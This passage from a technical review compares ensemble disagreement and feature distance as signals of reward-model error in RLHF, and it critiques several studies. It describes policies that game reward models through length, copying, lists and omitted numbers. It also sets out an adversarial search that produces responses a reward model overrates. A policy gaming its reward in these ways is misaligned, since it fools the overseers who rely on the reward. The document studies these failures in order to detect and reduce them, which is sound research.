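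The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on preference data similar to their training data, with a standard deviation below one percentage point. But when choosing the best of the same 16 samples, two models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time. Reinforcement learning increased the disagreement, especially with a weak Kullback-Leibler penalty. Disagreement therefore grows as a policy shifts the text away from the training data, but these results don't show that it identifies individual errors.

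Different pretraining also improved the results. When the largest reward models chose the best of several summaries, the winner beat an ordinary output from the starting policy this often, according to a larger T5 reward model:

| Reward used for selection | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Single reward model (average) | 85.3% |
| Mean of five with different fine-tuning | 87.3% |
| Mean of five with different pretraining | 90.0% |

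These gains come from averaging. Of the rules Eisenstein and colleagues tried, the mean was usually the best or close to it, and the minimum was generally worse. Penalising disagreement rarely added much. Different pretraining seems to make the members' errors less alike, but the researchers didn't measure whether it also raises the correlation between disagreement and error.

They also found a problem with using the larger T5 model as the gold reward, because it had learned from the same preference data as the ensemble. Judging the policies with PaLM 2, a separate language model, revealed more cases where further training made them worse. A gold reward that shares the ensemble's errors will make the ensemble look safer than it is.

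### Errors that all the members share

Policies still exploited the ensembles with different pretraining. Eisenstein and colleagues looked for habits that were much more common after reinforcement learning than in the preference data, and found several:

- **Length:** summaries doubled in length when the reward was based on people's preferences between summaries. In the training data, preferred summaries were only slightly longer than rejected ones.
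- **Copying:** the longest passage that a summary had in common with the original text also doubled. The data showed only a slight preference for copying.
- **Missing numbers:** when the reward was for factual consistency, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. A summary that makes fewer specific claims has fewer chances to be wrong.
- **Lists:** about half of an assistant's answers became lists, compared with 8% of both preferred and rejected answers in the data.

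For the first three habits, policies trained on individual members changed in the same way as the policy trained on the ensemble. The result for lists is less clear, because their share reached about half for only three of the five members. These experiments used the mean rule, which doesn't penalize disagreement. Such a penalty might have discouraged lists if the other two members rewarded them less, but it could do little about a habit that all five rewarded equally.

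Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between better and worse responses but underestimate it far from the training data. A policy can move to a region where every member of the ensemble extends the same trend. In the earlier example of answer lengths, every member could learn that longer is better and make the same mistake on long answers.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, express the limit mathematically. Suppose each member's error on a response is c + u, where c is the same for every member and u is its own independent error. For J members,

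variance of the mean score's error = Var(c) + Var(u) / J,

expected disagreement = Var(u) · (J − 1) / J.

Disagreement doesn't depend on the shared error, c. With five members and variances of 1 for both the shared and individual errors, the mean score's error has a variance of 1.2 and the expected disagreement is 0.8. If the variance of the shared error rises to 4, the variance of the mean score's error rises to 4.2, but the expected disagreement stays at 0.8. Adding members can reduce only the 0.2 that comes from individual errors.

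No calculation on the scores alone can recover an error that every model in the ensemble shares. Suppose every model scores a response 2 points higher if it is a list. Either lists are worth 2 points more, or every model overrates them by 2 points. The scores are the same in both cases, so distinguishing the cases requires outside evidence, such as human judgements or an answer key, or an assumption about how errors arise.

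*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows that if the members' errors average out to zero, a policy trained on a growing ensemble approaches the best achievable gold reward, with a shortfall proportional to 1/√n for n members. If the members share a bias, training still converges, but to the policy that is best for the biased average.

Afrin and Shihab also estimated that four real reward models were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. If the models are equally accurate, this implies an average correlation of about 0.56 between their errors. The true correlation may be lower, because they measured errors against another learned model. When that model is wrong, all four appear to be wrong in the same direction.

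A second test avoided this problem by using school maths questions with known answers. For each question, an ensemble of five reward models chose one of 32 answers from a small language model. On 120 test questions, the ensemble's mean chose a correct answer 10.0% of the time. Using the mean instead of a single model added 2.8 percentage points, averaged over all the individual models. Penalising disagreement made no detectable difference. The worst-case and variance rules each chose a correct answer 10.8% of the time, which is one question more than the mean. But only about 37% of the test questions had a correct answer among the 32, so the test could easily have missed a modest effect.

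### Several heads on one network

An ensemble of separate heads on one network takes the least compute, but the heads share the features that may cause the errors. In *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) trained one network with three linear heads and used the lowest of the three scores. In reinforcement learning, this still prevented most of the overoptimisation seen with a single reward, and the resulting policy was about as good as one trained on three complete reward models.

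Fine-tuning reward models separately from the same starting point may add little useful variety. The gold reward may also have missed errors they shared, because it came from a larger model in the same OPT family.

*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* measures how much reward models disagree. The researchers partly trained a reward model based on Gemma-2B, froze everything except its head, and added nine more heads. They trained all ten heads on the same preference data, then scored the preferred responses in RewardBench's chat, chat-hard, safety and reasoning categories. The variance of the ten scores averaged more than 4 in every category, which corresponds to a standard deviation of more than 2 points. That is large for a reward model, since a gap of 2 points between two responses means an 88% predicted chance that people prefer the higher-scoring one.

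The score gap between preferred and rejected responses also varied substantially across the heads, so arbitrary constants can't be the whole explanation. But the paper doesn't compare the variance on correctly ranked pairs with the variance on wrongly ranked ones, so it doesn't show whether the heads disagree more when they are wrong.

Much of this disagreement may come from the heads' random starting weights. With the published learning rate and 2,060 training steps, the optimiser could move each weight by only about 0.01, while starting weights in a layer of this size are typically 0.01 to 0.02. If the weights barely changed, the variance of a response's scores mostly reflects the length of its feature vector and has little to do with whether the training comparisons covered anything similar.

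The researchers also trained 80 small GPT-2 policies with a Kullback-Leibler penalty that was stronger for responses with more disagreement, as measured by the variance, and 80 with the usual penalty. By the gold reward, 5% of the first group did worse than the starting policy, compared with 29% of the second. Average quality was about the same in both groups.

The more consistent results could come simply from a stronger penalty, rather than from knowing where the heads disagree. The new method multiplies the penalty by the variance, so if variances on GPT-2's responses were also above 4, the penalty was on average more than four times as strong as the usual one. Comparing the method with a fixed penalty of the same average strength would show which explanation is right.

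### Searching for disagreement

Ordinary outputs may contain few of the errors that a policy would eventually exploit. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, therefore trained a policy to find them. The policy writes a response y to a prompt and receives the reward

R₁(y) − λR₂(y),

where R₁ is the reward model under attack and R₂ is a second reward model. This applies only if R₁ scores the response above its average for the starting policy's answers to that prompt. Otherwise the policy gets a much lower reward. The researchers tried values of λ from 8 to 12, so the policy mainly looks for responses that R₂ considers terrible and R₁ considers better than average.

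In a controlled test, a 70-billion-parameter reward model served as the gold reward, and R₁ and R₂ were 8-billion-parameter models that differed only in the order of their training data. An attack succeeded if R₁ rated the response above average while its gold reward was at least 1.96 standard deviations below average. The search succeeded on all 128 test prompts, while training a policy against R₁ for too long succeeded on about 1%.

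They then attacked three leading public reward models and asked people to compare the results with ordinary responses.

| Reward model under attack | People judged the attack response worse | A fault the model rewarded |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100% | Repeating the prompt |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83% | Nonsense in the middle of a long answer |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79% | Missing punctuation |

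Each percentage comes from about 50 responses, but the errors are clearly real. When reward models disagree extremely about a response and the model under attack scores it highly, that model has probably overrated it.

Disagreement was much less informative about ordinary responses than about attack responses. In the controlled test, its correlation with the gold reward was −0.05 for the starting policy's responses and −0.70 for the attack responses. Bukharin and colleagues conclude that penalising disagreement throughout training may mostly add noise.

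The first correlation is with quality, not error. Disagreement could be high both when R₁ overrates a bad response and when it underrates a good one, and it would then track errors well but have no correlation with quality. The second correlation partly reflects how the search works. R₁'s scores were similar for the two sets of responses, so among the attack responses disagreement was high mainly where R₂'s score was low. The correlation of −0.70 may therefore show mostly that R₂ gave bad responses low scores.

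Bukharin and colleagues used the attacks to improve the reward model. They added about 1,000 pairs to the training data, each with an ordinary response marked as better than an attack response, and retrained the model. After two rounds of this, the search no longer succeeded. Policies trained against the improved model kept getting better for two to three times as many steps as usual, though the whole process took three times as much computing. Using many more attack pairs made the final policies worse, possibly because the attacks were too similar to one another.

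People didn't label these pairs. The method assumes that a response is bad if R₂ gives it a very low score, so when R₂ is wrong, training on the new label makes R₁ repeat the mistake.

The search also moves away from errors that both models share. Suppose λ = 10 and both models give a worthless response a score of 3. The policy's reward is 3 − 10 × 3 = −27. If R₁ gives another worthless response 3 and R₂ gives it −2, the reward is 3 − 10 × (−2) = 23. Training makes the second kind of response more common and the first kind rarer, although R₁ is equally wrong about both. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss responses that all the reward models overrate.

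A failed search therefore shows only that the policy could no longer find errors that R₂ can detect. Choosing an R₂ with different pretraining and preference data should widen the range of errors the search can find. To find the remaining errors, someone has to check responses that both models score highly.

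## Which predicts errors better, distance or disagreement?

Among methods that need less compute, distance does slightly better than disagreement in the studies that compare them. But none of these studies tests both signals on the same reward model's ranking errors. Some compare reward models that rank pairs differently, and others compare the policies trained with each signal.

### Three ensembles and one distance

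*RewardUQ* (ETH Zurich, February 2026) is the broadest comparison, covering three ensemble methods and one distance-based method.

| Method | What it trains | Uncertainty of a response |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of heads | 20 small networks on top of a frozen language model | Standard deviation of the 20 scores |
| Ensemble of adapters | 8 small sets of added weights, spread through the language model | Standard deviation of the 8 scores |
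| Dropout | One DPO model | Standard deviation of 20 scores, each with different features switched off |
| Bayesian linear head | One weighted sum of frozen features | Information-weighted distance, √(hᵀM⁻¹h) |

Each method puts an interval of r ± βu around a reward r with uncertainty u, and a prediction is confident if the two intervals don't overlap:

|r(A) − r(B)| > β(u(A) + u(B)).

This rule depends on the predicted gap as well as the uncertainty. If u were the same for every response, the rule would pick out the pairs with large gaps, so a method could do well even if its uncertainty estimates were useless. *RewardUQ* notes that some researchers use the gap alone as an uncertainty score, but it doesn't test that option, so its results can't show how much information distance or disagreement adds beyond the gap.

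The intervals also have different widths because β is 2 for the ensemble of heads and for dropout, but 0.5 for the Bayesian head. If both responses have an uncertainty of 1, any gap above 1 counts as confident for the Bayesian head, while the gap must be above 4 for the ensemble of heads. The Bayesian uncertainty is also too small even before it is multiplied by β, because it leaves out the p(1 − p) factors. These are never more than 0.25, so omitting them at least halves the uncertainty in directions that the comparisons tested well. Each method is in effect judged at a single cut-off, and the cut-offs aren't comparable. AUROC would avoid this because it covers every cut-off.

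### A score that mixes accuracy with error detection

*RewardUQ* counts how many predictions are confident and right (CT) and how many are confident and wrong (CF). If T predictions are right in total and F are wrong, the ranking score is

CT / (T + 0.2F) − CF / (F + 0.2T).

The 0.2 is a compromise between 0 and 1. If it were 0, accuracy would not affect the score, which would only compare how often right and wrong predictions are confident. If it were 1, the score would be the number of confident right predictions minus the number of confident wrong ones, divided by the number of pairs.

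Even at 0.2, accuracy matters a great deal. Here is an invented example with 100 pairs.

| Model | Confident, right | Unconfident, right | Confident, wrong | Unconfident, wrong | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0.62 |
| B | 56 | 24 | 6 | 14 | 0.50 |

Model A is confident about everything, so its uncertainty detects none of its errors. Model B flags 14 of its 20 errors, but A gets the higher score because A is more accurate. The score may suit a developer who has to choose one reward model, but it is a poor guide to which signal finds errors.

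### The starting model matters more than the method

The researchers trained every method on three preference datasets of 62,000 to 273,000 pairs each and tested it on RewardBench. Some models started from Qwen3, a family of general language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and others from Skywork-Reward-V2, a set of Qwen3 models already trained on about 26 million preference pairs. To save compute, the researchers tested adapters and dropout only on models of up to 4 billion parameters.

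The Bayesian head had the highest ranking score in most settings, but the ensemble of heads did better after training on UltraFeedback. *RewardUQ* concludes that the model's size and starting point matter most.

Starting from Skywork raised accuracy and the number of confident, correct predictions, especially for the Bayesian head. When the models started from plain Qwen3, the two methods with frozen features did worse than adapters and dropout, which can adjust the features during training. This fits Yu and colleagues' best-of-N results, where distance also worked best in features learned from preference data.

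But starting from Skywork makes the distance harder to interpret, because the matrix M covers only the new comparisons, not the 26 million pairs that shaped the features. A response can be far from the new data but very similar to something in the old data. Distance then measures how well the new comparisons determine the final weights, not how familiar the response is.

The ranking score improved with model size, but by smaller and smaller amounts. Confident errors also became less common as models grew, but this decline was slower than the rise in confident correct predictions. *RewardUQ* attributes this difference to overconfidence in the larger models.

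The methods differed little in calibration, with expected calibration error typically below 0.10 for all of them. This is partly because the researchers had first rejected any settings with a calibration error above 0.05 on UltraFeedback.

The ranking score also pools RewardBench's categories, so a method can score higher by assigning low confidence to a whole category in which its reward model makes many errors. The same problem affected Xu and colleagues' routing results.

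### Warning signs during policy training

Zhang and colleagues had already compared distance with ensembles in 2024. They wanted to know which signal rises when the learned reward and the gold reward part during policy training. A 13-billion-parameter gold reward model labelled the comparisons, and they reversed 30% of the labels at random. They trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on the result, then trained a policy against it for 1,500 steps. To provoke overoptimisation, they left out the Kullback-Leibler penalty. Every 10 steps they recorded both rewards and three measures of uncertainty:

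- distance in the reward model's last layer
- disagreement among three 3-billion-parameter reward models
- disagreement among three 7-billion-parameter reward models

On both Anthropic's dialogues and the summaries of Reddit posts, distance rose as the gap between the learned and gold rewards grew. Disagreement among the 3-billion-parameter models followed the gap less closely and didn't rise steadily on the summaries. Using five of these models instead of three didn't help.

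Zhang and colleagues conclude that distance predicts errors better than an ensemble of about the same total size. They claim no advantage over the ensemble of 7-billion-parameter models, which they included only for completeness. The smaller ensemble was at a disadvantage because its members were weaker and didn't include the reward model whose errors they were supposed to flag. The result is a good argument for using distance when memory is limited, but it doesn't show that distance is the better signal when the models are equally good.

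The experiment also tracks averages over time, and as explained earlier, distance and error can both grow during training even if distance doesn't predict the error on individual outputs. But a steady rise isn't guaranteed. When Zhang and colleagues tried a Gaussian process on the same features, its uncertainty on the summaries rose sharply between steps 100 and 500, while the two rewards still agreed.

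Research on world models, networks that predict the results of actions, shows that much of a signal's success can come from timing. In *Nothing to Disagree About* (2026), the number of steps since the start of a prediction ranked physical errors as well as ensemble disagreement did. Disagreement was much less informative among predictions at the same step. Zhang and colleagues would need a similar comparison within each training step to show that distance predicts which responses the reward model overrates.

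### Better policies do not reveal the better signal

Zhang and colleagues also trained policies with each signal as a penalty. GPT-4 compared the responses, and people decided the cases where its judgments were inconsistent. On 200 dialogue prompts, the policy with the distance penalty beat the one with the 3-billion-parameter ensemble penalty 39.5% to 31.0%, a difference that could easily be chance. On 100 summaries, it won clearly, 64% to 26%. But by the paper's formula, the ensemble's policy also learned from the average score of the three smaller models, so it may have lost because its reward was worse.

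How a penalty uses distance can matter as much as the choice of signal. Suppose a policy writes two responses with features (1, 0) and (−1, 0), each with an uncertainty of 1. Penalising the responses separately gives an average penalty of 1. But any error in the reward model's weight on the first feature overrates one response as much as it underrates the other, so the average reward is correct. Zhang and colleagues' main method, AdvPO, therefore penalises the uncertainty of the policy's average feature vector, which is zero here.

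AdvPO beat separate penalties based on the same distance by 67% to 30% on summaries. That 37-point margin is nearly the same as the 38 points gained by replacing the ensemble with distance. Much of AdvPO's margin came from another part of the method, which compares the policy's responses with good reference answers. The full method beat a version without those answers by 74% to 17%.

Miao and colleagues compared their policies with policies trained on ensembles under each of Coste and colleagues' three rules. The table shows results against the rule that subtracts a multiple of the variance, which uses disagreement most directly. Each figure is the percentage of comparisons won minus the percentage lost, with GPT-4 as the judge.

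| Base model | Helpfulness, bottleneck reward model alone | Helpfulness, with distance penalty | Harmlessness, bottleneck reward model alone | Harmlessness, with distance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 33.1 | 34.4 | 40.5 | 45.7 |
| Llama3-8B | 17.1 | 19.2 | 42.3 | 49.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 30.1 | 40.5 | 31.3 | 43.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 25.3 | 32.1 | 36.5 | 45.7 |

The policies with the distance penalty easily outperformed those trained with the ensemble, but on average more than four-fifths of their lead remained without the penalty. Most of the improvement therefore came from the bottleneck reward model, which was trained differently and generalised better.

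Penalising disagreement did not reliably strengthen the ensembles either. With Mistral and Qwen, the plain average of the ensemble's scores, which ignores disagreement, was the hardest to beat on both kinds of prompt. With the two Llama models, the worst-case rule was the hardest to beat.

### Accuracy on the most trusted half

Another way to compare signals is to measure prediction error only on the cases with the lowest uncertainty according to each signal. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, from June 2026, does this with the least uncertain half of the test responses. Its reward models predict the rating of a single response instead of ranking a pair.

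The paper's own method trains a reward model to predict several quantiles of a response's rating, such as the 10th percentile, the median and the 90th percentile. It then uses held-out ratings to find how wide an interval must be to contain the true rating 90% of the time, and takes that width as the uncertainty. These are some of the results on UltraFeedback.

| How the half was chosen | Mean squared error | Variation in ratings left unexplained |
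|---|---|---|
| At random | 1.48 | 44% |
| Dropout | 0.95 | 39% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.47 | 37% |
| Interval width | 0.38 | 21% |

Choosing responses by ensemble disagreement cut the squared error by 68%, but the two columns together imply that ratings in the chosen half also varied 62% less than those in a random half. Similar ratings are easier to predict, even for a model that always guesses the average, so the drop in squared error overstates the benefit of using disagreement. The unexplained share understates it, because the same error makes up a larger share of the variation when ratings vary less. Choosing by disagreement probably did select more predictable responses, though the benefit was smaller than the 68% drop suggests.

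These results do not include a distance measure. The most similar baseline listed in the paper, a Bayesian last layer, is not in the results table. The test data also came from the same datasets as the training data, where distance should be least useful. The paper acknowledges that its intervals may be unreliable if a policy moves far from that data.

### Closer to the data, but with more disagreement

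Distance and disagreement can also point in opposite directions, as Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report in *Pessimism's Paradox*. They trained a 14-billion-parameter policy on UltraFeedback using DPO with three values of β. A higher β is more conservative because it holds the policy closer to its starting point. They then trained each policy further on school maths problems, using the average score of three small reward models.

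| β | Distance from the centroid | Ensemble disagreement | Measured exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.310 | 0.175 | 1.80 | 31.1 |
| 1.000 | Between the two | 2.03 | 43.0 |
| 2.379 | 0.163 | 2.09 | 145.8 |

The most conservative policy wrote the responses closest to the reward model's training data, but the reward models disagreed most about those responses, and the policy had the highest measured exploitation. On these figures, a developer who relied on distance would have worried least about this policy.

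The evidence for this is weak. The paper reports a perfect rank correlation with a p-value below 0.05, but the correlation rests on only three results, which would fall into a given order by chance one time in six, so the p-value is wrong. The paper also contradicts itself about distance. The main text and one figure place the conservative policies' responses closer to the training data, which the measured values support, but another figure's caption and the conclusion place them further away.

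Distance and disagreement may not have been measured on the same outputs. According to the paper's outline of the procedure, the researchers measured distance before the maths training and disagreement during it. The distance measure is also crude, because it is the cosine distance from a single centroid, which they estimated from roughly 220 examples of general chat, although the policies were answering maths questions. Disagreement is the spread of raw scores from three models, so arbitrary constants in those scores could account for much of it.

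The measure of exploitation has a more serious problem. At each evaluation, Sahoo and colleagues compute

(learned reward / initial learned reward) − (accuracy / initial accuracy),

and they count only the positive values as exploitation. Most values were negative, which means that accuracy had grown more than the learned reward. The paper wrongly reads this as a sign that the reward models were overestimating.

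With the lowest β, the value fell as far as −3 million, probably because this policy got every question wrong in the first evaluation. The formula adds a constant of about 0.00000012 to the initial accuracy to avoid dividing by zero, so a later accuracy of 36% would be divided by that constant alone, giving 3 million. The difference could then be positive only when the policy got every question wrong again. The measure would therefore show very little exploitation of the reward models by this policy, however much there was.

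The general idea is still plausible because distance from a centroid doesn't reflect which differences between responses the training comparisons tested. A policy could write typical-looking answers that differ in ways the reward models never learned to judge, and separately trained reward models might then disagree about them.

World models show the opposite pattern, with disagreement predicting error poorly far from the training data. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.68 between disagreement and error when the actions came from a policy trained for the task, but only 0.03 when they were random. Disagreement combined with a score for closeness to the training data ranked the errors better than disagreement alone. In *Nothing to Disagree About*, unfamiliar actions raised the physical error after ten steps to 2.6 times its usual level, but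 disagreement to only 1.2 times.

Preferences differ from physics, so these figures don't carry over directly to reward models. But the ensemble in *Nothing to Disagree About* is built on frozen features, like a set of reward heads on one network, so the heads could share blind spots too. Distance may be most useful where such an ensemble is too confident.

### Cost and access to the training data

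Computing distance takes little extra compute because the reward model has already computed the features. Hahami and colleagues point out that a Bayesian last layer needs one pass through the model and one multiplication by a square matrix. With 4,096 features, the matrix step takes about 17 million individual multiplications, while a 7-billion-parameter model needs billions per token.

An ensemble of complete reward models multiplies the compute needed for training and scoring. Zhang and colleagues object particularly to keeping all the members in memory while a policy trains. Adapters save most of the memory, but each one still needs its own pass through the language model.

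A set of heads takes as little compute as distance. With 4,096 features, 20 heads of the size used in *RewardUQ* need about 11 million multiplications. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) adds an ensemble of up to 100 small members to a reward model with about nine billion parameters, to help choose which responses people should compare. The ensemble needs little extra compute. Saving compute is therefore a reason to avoid full ensembles, but it doesn't favour distance over heads.

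Measuring distance requires the comparisons used to train the reward model, or at least the matrix M. A developer who doesn't want to release the comparisons could publish M instead. With 4,096 features, M contains about 8 million distinct numbers. A user who has neither can measure distance only from a substitute, such as a policy's typical outputs.

A user without the training comparisons can't train matching ensemble members either, but they can run several public reward models on the same outputs and see whether the rankings differ. These models learned from different annotators, though, so they may disagree because the annotators' standards differ and not because any model has made a mistake.

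### Designing a fair test

A fair test would use one reward model and keep its rankings fixed. Researchers would train the other ensemble members on the same comparisons but use them only to measure disagreement, not to average the scores. Afrin and Shihab note that an ensemble whose members make unrelated errors can disagree widely and still have an accurate average.

The outputs should come from a policy trained against that reward model. At several stages of training, the researchers would sample pairs of responses to the same prompts. They would also pair best-of-N winners with ordinary samples. The reward model always prefers the winner in those pairs, so whenever the ordinary response is actually better, best-of-N has exploited a reward-model error.

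Answer keys can identify errors in maths and code. For open-ended questions, several people should judge each pair to separate real errors from matters of taste. A gold reward model is a reasonable substitute only if its pretraining and preference data both differ from those of the reward model being tested.

For each pair, the researchers would then compute:

- the size of the predicted gap, as a measure of plain confidence
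- the information-weighted distance of the difference between the two responses
- the larger of the two responses' Mahalanobis distances
- the standard deviation of the gap across the ensemble
- the predicted gap divided by the information-weighted distance, and by the standard deviation

Plain confidence may be a strong baseline. In *ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of image classifiers, adding a simple distance from class centroids to the classifier's confidence did not improve error detection. Distance and confidence were only partly related, with a rank correlation of about 0.39, but the part of the distance unrelated to confidence may have been mostly noise. *ShiftGuard* notes that a full Mahalanobis or nearest-neighbour distance might do better. Response length and training step are also worth including as baselines, since either might explain why distance or disagreement appears to predict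 errors.

The researchers should compare each misranked pair only with correctly ranked pairs from the same subject, training stage and difficulty level, so that subject and difficulty don't distort the result. They shouldn't define difficulty by how often other reward models fail, because that is nearly the same as disagreement. Better measures are how often the policy solves a maths problem, or a controlled change like the three styles in RM-Bench.

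The test needs a few thousand pairs. With 1,000 pairs, of which 30% are misranked, an AUROC of about 0.65 has a standard error of about 0.02, which is too large to reliably distinguish 0.65 from 0.68. With 3,000 pairs, a difference of 0.05 would be clear.

The researchers should also report results separately for pairs on which the ensemble members predict nearly the same gap. The members share any errors on these pairs, so disagreement can reveal almost none of them. If distance still separates wrong rankings from right ones on these pairs, it is worth using alongside an ensemble, even if disagreement has the higher AUROC overall.
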